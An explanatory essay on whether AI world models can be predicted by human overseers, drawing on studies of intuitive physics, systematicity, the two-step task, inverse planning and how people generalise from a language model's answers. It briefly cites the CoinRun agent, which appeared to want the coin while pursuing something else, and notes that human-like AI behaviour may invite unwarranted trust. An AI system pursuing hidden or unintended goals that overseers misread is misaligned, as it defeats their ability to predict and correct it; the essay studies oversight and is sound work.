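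People also make mistakes that a noisy but accurate simulator wouldn't make. When they draw the path of a pendulum's weight after the string is cut, they often get even the general shape wrong, but they do much better when they place a basket to catch it. The physics is the same in both tasks, so a single simulator can't easily explain both results.

Davis and colleagues also cite experiments in which people often failed to notice that one or two objects had appeared or vanished, although a simulator would have to keep track of them all. In others, people rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Counting simulated runs can't produce this error, because if a ball hits the wall in 6 of 10 runs, it can't hit the wall and then roll into a hole in 7 of them. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues argue in *Limits on simulation approaches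 in intuitive physics* that core commitments of simulation theories conflict with what psychologists know about the mind more generally.

Defenders of simulation reply that the simulator in people's heads is approximate. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many of the errors arise when researchers use abstract diagrams or ask for explanations, tasks that people may handle with a separate system for explicit reasoning. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) propose that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. This could account for the conjunction fallacy, because two questions about one scene may lead people to simulate different parts of it, so the two answers come from different simulations.

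These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, since a simulator that can skip objects and switch to rules could fit almost any result. Recent experiments have begun to identify which shortcuts people use. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked students how far a cup of marbles would have to tilt before one fell out. When a small tilt was enough, the students guessed too high, as a noisy simulation does. When the cup needed a large tilt, they guessed too low, and a weighted sum of four features, such as the cup's shape and how full it was, fitted their answers better than simulation did. The researchers conclude that people simulate short events and switch to a rule when simulating would take too long. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains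 people's reaction time*, found signs of a similar mixture in how long people take to answer.

*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) concludes that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. In the experiments, described in Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people watched one or two bouncing balls vanish and judged when they would have hit the ground. They were fairly good with one ball but struggled with two, even when they could earn money for a correct answer. They did much better when both balls stayed in view. An overseer who has to imagine a rollout may therefore be unable to follow even two robots approaching the same barrier. She should find it far easier to follow the rollout on a screen, which is a point in favour of simulators with a good decoder.

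People simplify shapes as well. In a 2023 experiment, 178 people watched one polygon move towards another, which vanished before the collision, and pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier for collisions with a hollow side than for those with a bulging one, as if they had partly filled in the hollow. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* compares the mind to game software, which simulates physics separately from drawing detailed images.

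In *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) tested whether computer-vision networks also fill in hollows. The networks' outlines were too coarse to match people's judgements early in training and too fine by the end. They matched best in between, and larger networks tended to reach that point sooner. Simply smoothing the true outlines matched people's judgements equally well, so the networks may not process shapes as people do. An error of 31 milliseconds would also rarely matter to an overseer. Still, as training made the networks more accurate, their outlines eventually became a worse match for people's judgements.

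### Thoughts made of reusable parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this feature of thought systematicity. We would expect it if a thought consists of separate parts (John, the girl, loving) in a structure that determines who loves whom. A network of associations might handle one of these thoughts and not the other, so its design alone can't explain why people who can think one can always think the other.

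One reply is that networks can learn to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would be one way of building a system of symbols and rules. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people did. A network evidently doesn't need built-in symbols to generalise in this way, though it may have learned something equivalent to them.

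The modern version of the theory is more modest. In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum describe a language of thought as a cluster of six properties, including separate constituents, roles that different things can fill, and logical operators such as "not" and "or". They find signs of this cluster in adult perception, in infants and in other animals, but accept that minds also use other formats. Program code has most of these properties, so people should find a world model written as code relatively natural to reason about, at least if it is short.

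Systematicity matters to an overseer because it determines how far she can generalise from what she has seen. Suppose a robot has stopped for a worker in the long corridor and for a pallet in the short one. If its world model is systematic, she can expect it to stop for a worker in the short corridor too. If the model is a lookup table, she can't be sure until she has checked that entry. With 20 kinds of obstacle and 20 places, she may have to test all 400 combinations if the model is a table, but she can predict them from what she knows about 40 parts if it is systematic and the parts don't interact.

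### Habits and plans in the two-step task

People sometimes make choices without consulting any model of the world. The two-step task, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, separates choices based on a model from choices that repeat whatever was rewarded before. In a popular version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and the blue planet 30% of the time, while ship B does the reverse. On arrival, the player makes a second choice and may win a reward. The chances of winning change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

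Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on the blue planet, which ship A reaches only 30% of the time, and wins. A player who acts from habit will take ship A again because it led to a reward, but a player with a model of the task will take ship B, which reaches the blue planet 70% of the time. If the blue planet gives a reward 80% of the time and the red one 40%, the player wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of the time with ship B and 52% with ship A.

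Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the same people. Rewards generally made players more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect was stronger after a usual flight than after an unusual one, as expected from planning. LeCun's proposed agent would mix the two in a similar way, planning new tasks and using a reactive policy for practised ones. To predict such an agent, an overseer would need to know whether it is planning or using the reactive policy.

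In 2020, however, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that players who received more detailed instructions relied mainly on a model of the task, with little sign of habit. They also showed that a player who plans with a mistaken model can look like someone who mixes planning with habit. An overseer who has only a record of an AI system's choices could likewise mistake a false belief for a habit, and then try to correct the wrong fault.

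### Working backwards from actions to goals

People are harder to predict than falling blocks because they act on goals and beliefs that nobody can see. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an observer works backwards from what someone does. She assumes that people choose fairly good ways to reach their goals, though not always the best, then asks which goal would best explain the actions. With beliefs included, Bayes' rule gives

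P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief).

The last term is how plausible the goal and belief were before the observer saw anything. She gets the term before it by working out what someone with that goal and belief would probably do, which is ordinary planning. Baker and colleagues showed people a figure moving through a maze with three possible goals and asked them to rate how likely each goal was at several points along the path. The model's ratings were close to people's, especially when the model allowed the goal to change along the way.

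Later work by the same group added beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student knows that three food trucks visit the campus but only two can park there at a time. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round a corner, sees the Mexican truck and returns to the Korean one. Observers tend to infer that he likes the Lebanese truck best and had hoped to find it around the corner, though it never appears in the scene.

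The same method works on the two warehouse robots that share a world model. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that a robot cares only about steps and a 20% chance that it also values the charger on the long route. She tells it that the short corridor is closed with probability 0.3, so she knows what it believes. As before, the short route then costs 6.4 steps and the long one 8, or 5 for a robot that values the charger. She allows for some mistakes by assuming that a robot takes the long route with probability

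1 / (1 + e<sup>L − S</sup>),

where L and S are the costs of the long and short routes to that robot. This comes to 17% for the robot that cares only about steps and 80% for the one that values the charger. If the robot takes the long route, the probability that it values the charger rises from 20% to

0.2 × 0.80 / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.17) ≈ 54%.

A second long trip raises it to 85%. She can then forecast the probability that the robot will take the long route on its next trip as 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.17, or about 71%.

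This calculation can go badly wrong if the robot's way of choosing is nothing like what she assumes. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the explanations she has thought of, even when none of them is right. If the robot runs on a table that links the long route to the time of day, she will still become confident that it values the charger and wrongly expect it to seek out chargers elsewhere. Someone watching the CoinRun agent train would have concluded in the same way that it wanted the coin.

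### What people infer from one answer

Users of a language model often need to predict whether it will answer the next question correctly, which is simpler than predicting its goals. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people, after seeing a model's answer to one question, change their confidence that it will get another right.

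Each person in their survey first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The person then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change it, and used more of those in later rounds. By the end, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time, so people's generalisations follow patterns in the content of the questions.

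BERT predicted that people would change their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, a mistake in chemistry should affect people's confidence about a question on metabolism, but a correct answer about a television comedy should not affect their confidence about arithmetic. People also seem to take difficulty into account. A correct answer to an easy question about colours should tell them little about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer to the easy one should lower their expectations.

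These inferences can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who has seen model A fail at calculus asks it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who has seen model B solve a multivariable problem asks it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong. Model B is more capable, but it makes more mistakes in use because people misjudge which problems it can solve.

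To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's estimated confidence after they had seen one answer. If b is a person's confidence that the model will get a question right, the score is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, rescaled so that the average lies between 0 and 1. The weight α is how much more it matters to doubt wrong answers than to trust right ones. A person with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

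| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models tested when both kinds of error mattered equally, and lowest at the 99% threshold. A likely reason is that a capable model gives more right answers, which raise people's confidence even on questions it will get wrong. The score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on those questions. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, so people's estimated confidence in answers that turned out to be wrong averaged roughly 60% for every model.

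The differences in that last column are tiny, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's imitation of human judgement. They are stronger evidence that greater capability didn't help people spot a model's mistakes than that it made people worse at spotting them. Users can normally learn from more than one answer, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as people came to understand language models better.

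Some of the failures they found are failures of systematicity. Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then got an almost identically worded problem wrong. Seeing the first answer made people more confident that Llama-2 would get the second problem right. That inference would be reasonable about a person, because someone who can follow one set of swaps can usually follow another.

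### Does it help if a system resembles a person?

If a system shared people's beliefs, shortcuts and goals, an overseer could predict it by imagining what she would do in its place. This is a reasonable argument for giving systems human-like world models, but systems don't necessarily become more human-like as they become more capable. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at predicting how people read. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' vast training data and much better memory, and suggest giving models a more human-like memory. Developers who want the most capable system have little reason to do this.

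A system can also sound like a person without reasoning like one. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes language models trained to behave in a human-like way and warns that such behaviour may lead users to trust AI systems more than they should. The paper didn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, because people attribute goals and beliefs even to figures moving around a maze, and a fluent conversation gives them many more cues.

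One way to predict what a person will do is to ask them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well this works with language models. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the same behaviour better, at 0.35. Asking about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. A model's first-person answer may therefore mostly reflect what AI systems have in common, even if it sounds like self-knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour.

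It may be more useful for a system to be coherent than human-like. Smolin and Wilder's formula worked best on the most capable models, but Vafa and colleagues found no such benefit from capability at high stakes. The two studies tested different things, and they also used different predictors. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to the models' own decisions, whereas Vafa and colleagues used people's expectations after a single answer. An overseer might therefore predict a coherent but unfamiliar system quite well with the right tool, but badly by intuition.

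An overseer's confidence also affects which mistakes she catches. Suppose she reviews any action that she is less than 90% sure she can predict. She predicts a human-like robot correctly 95% of the time in familiar situations and 60% in unfamiliar ones, but she feels 95% sure in both, so she reviews none of its actions, including the 40% she gets wrong in unfamiliar situations. She predicts a less human-like robot correctly only 75% of the time, but she knows this, so she reviews everything it does. She could check whether her confidence is justified by writing down her predictions before each test and counting how many come true, as long as some of the tests involve unfamiliar situations.
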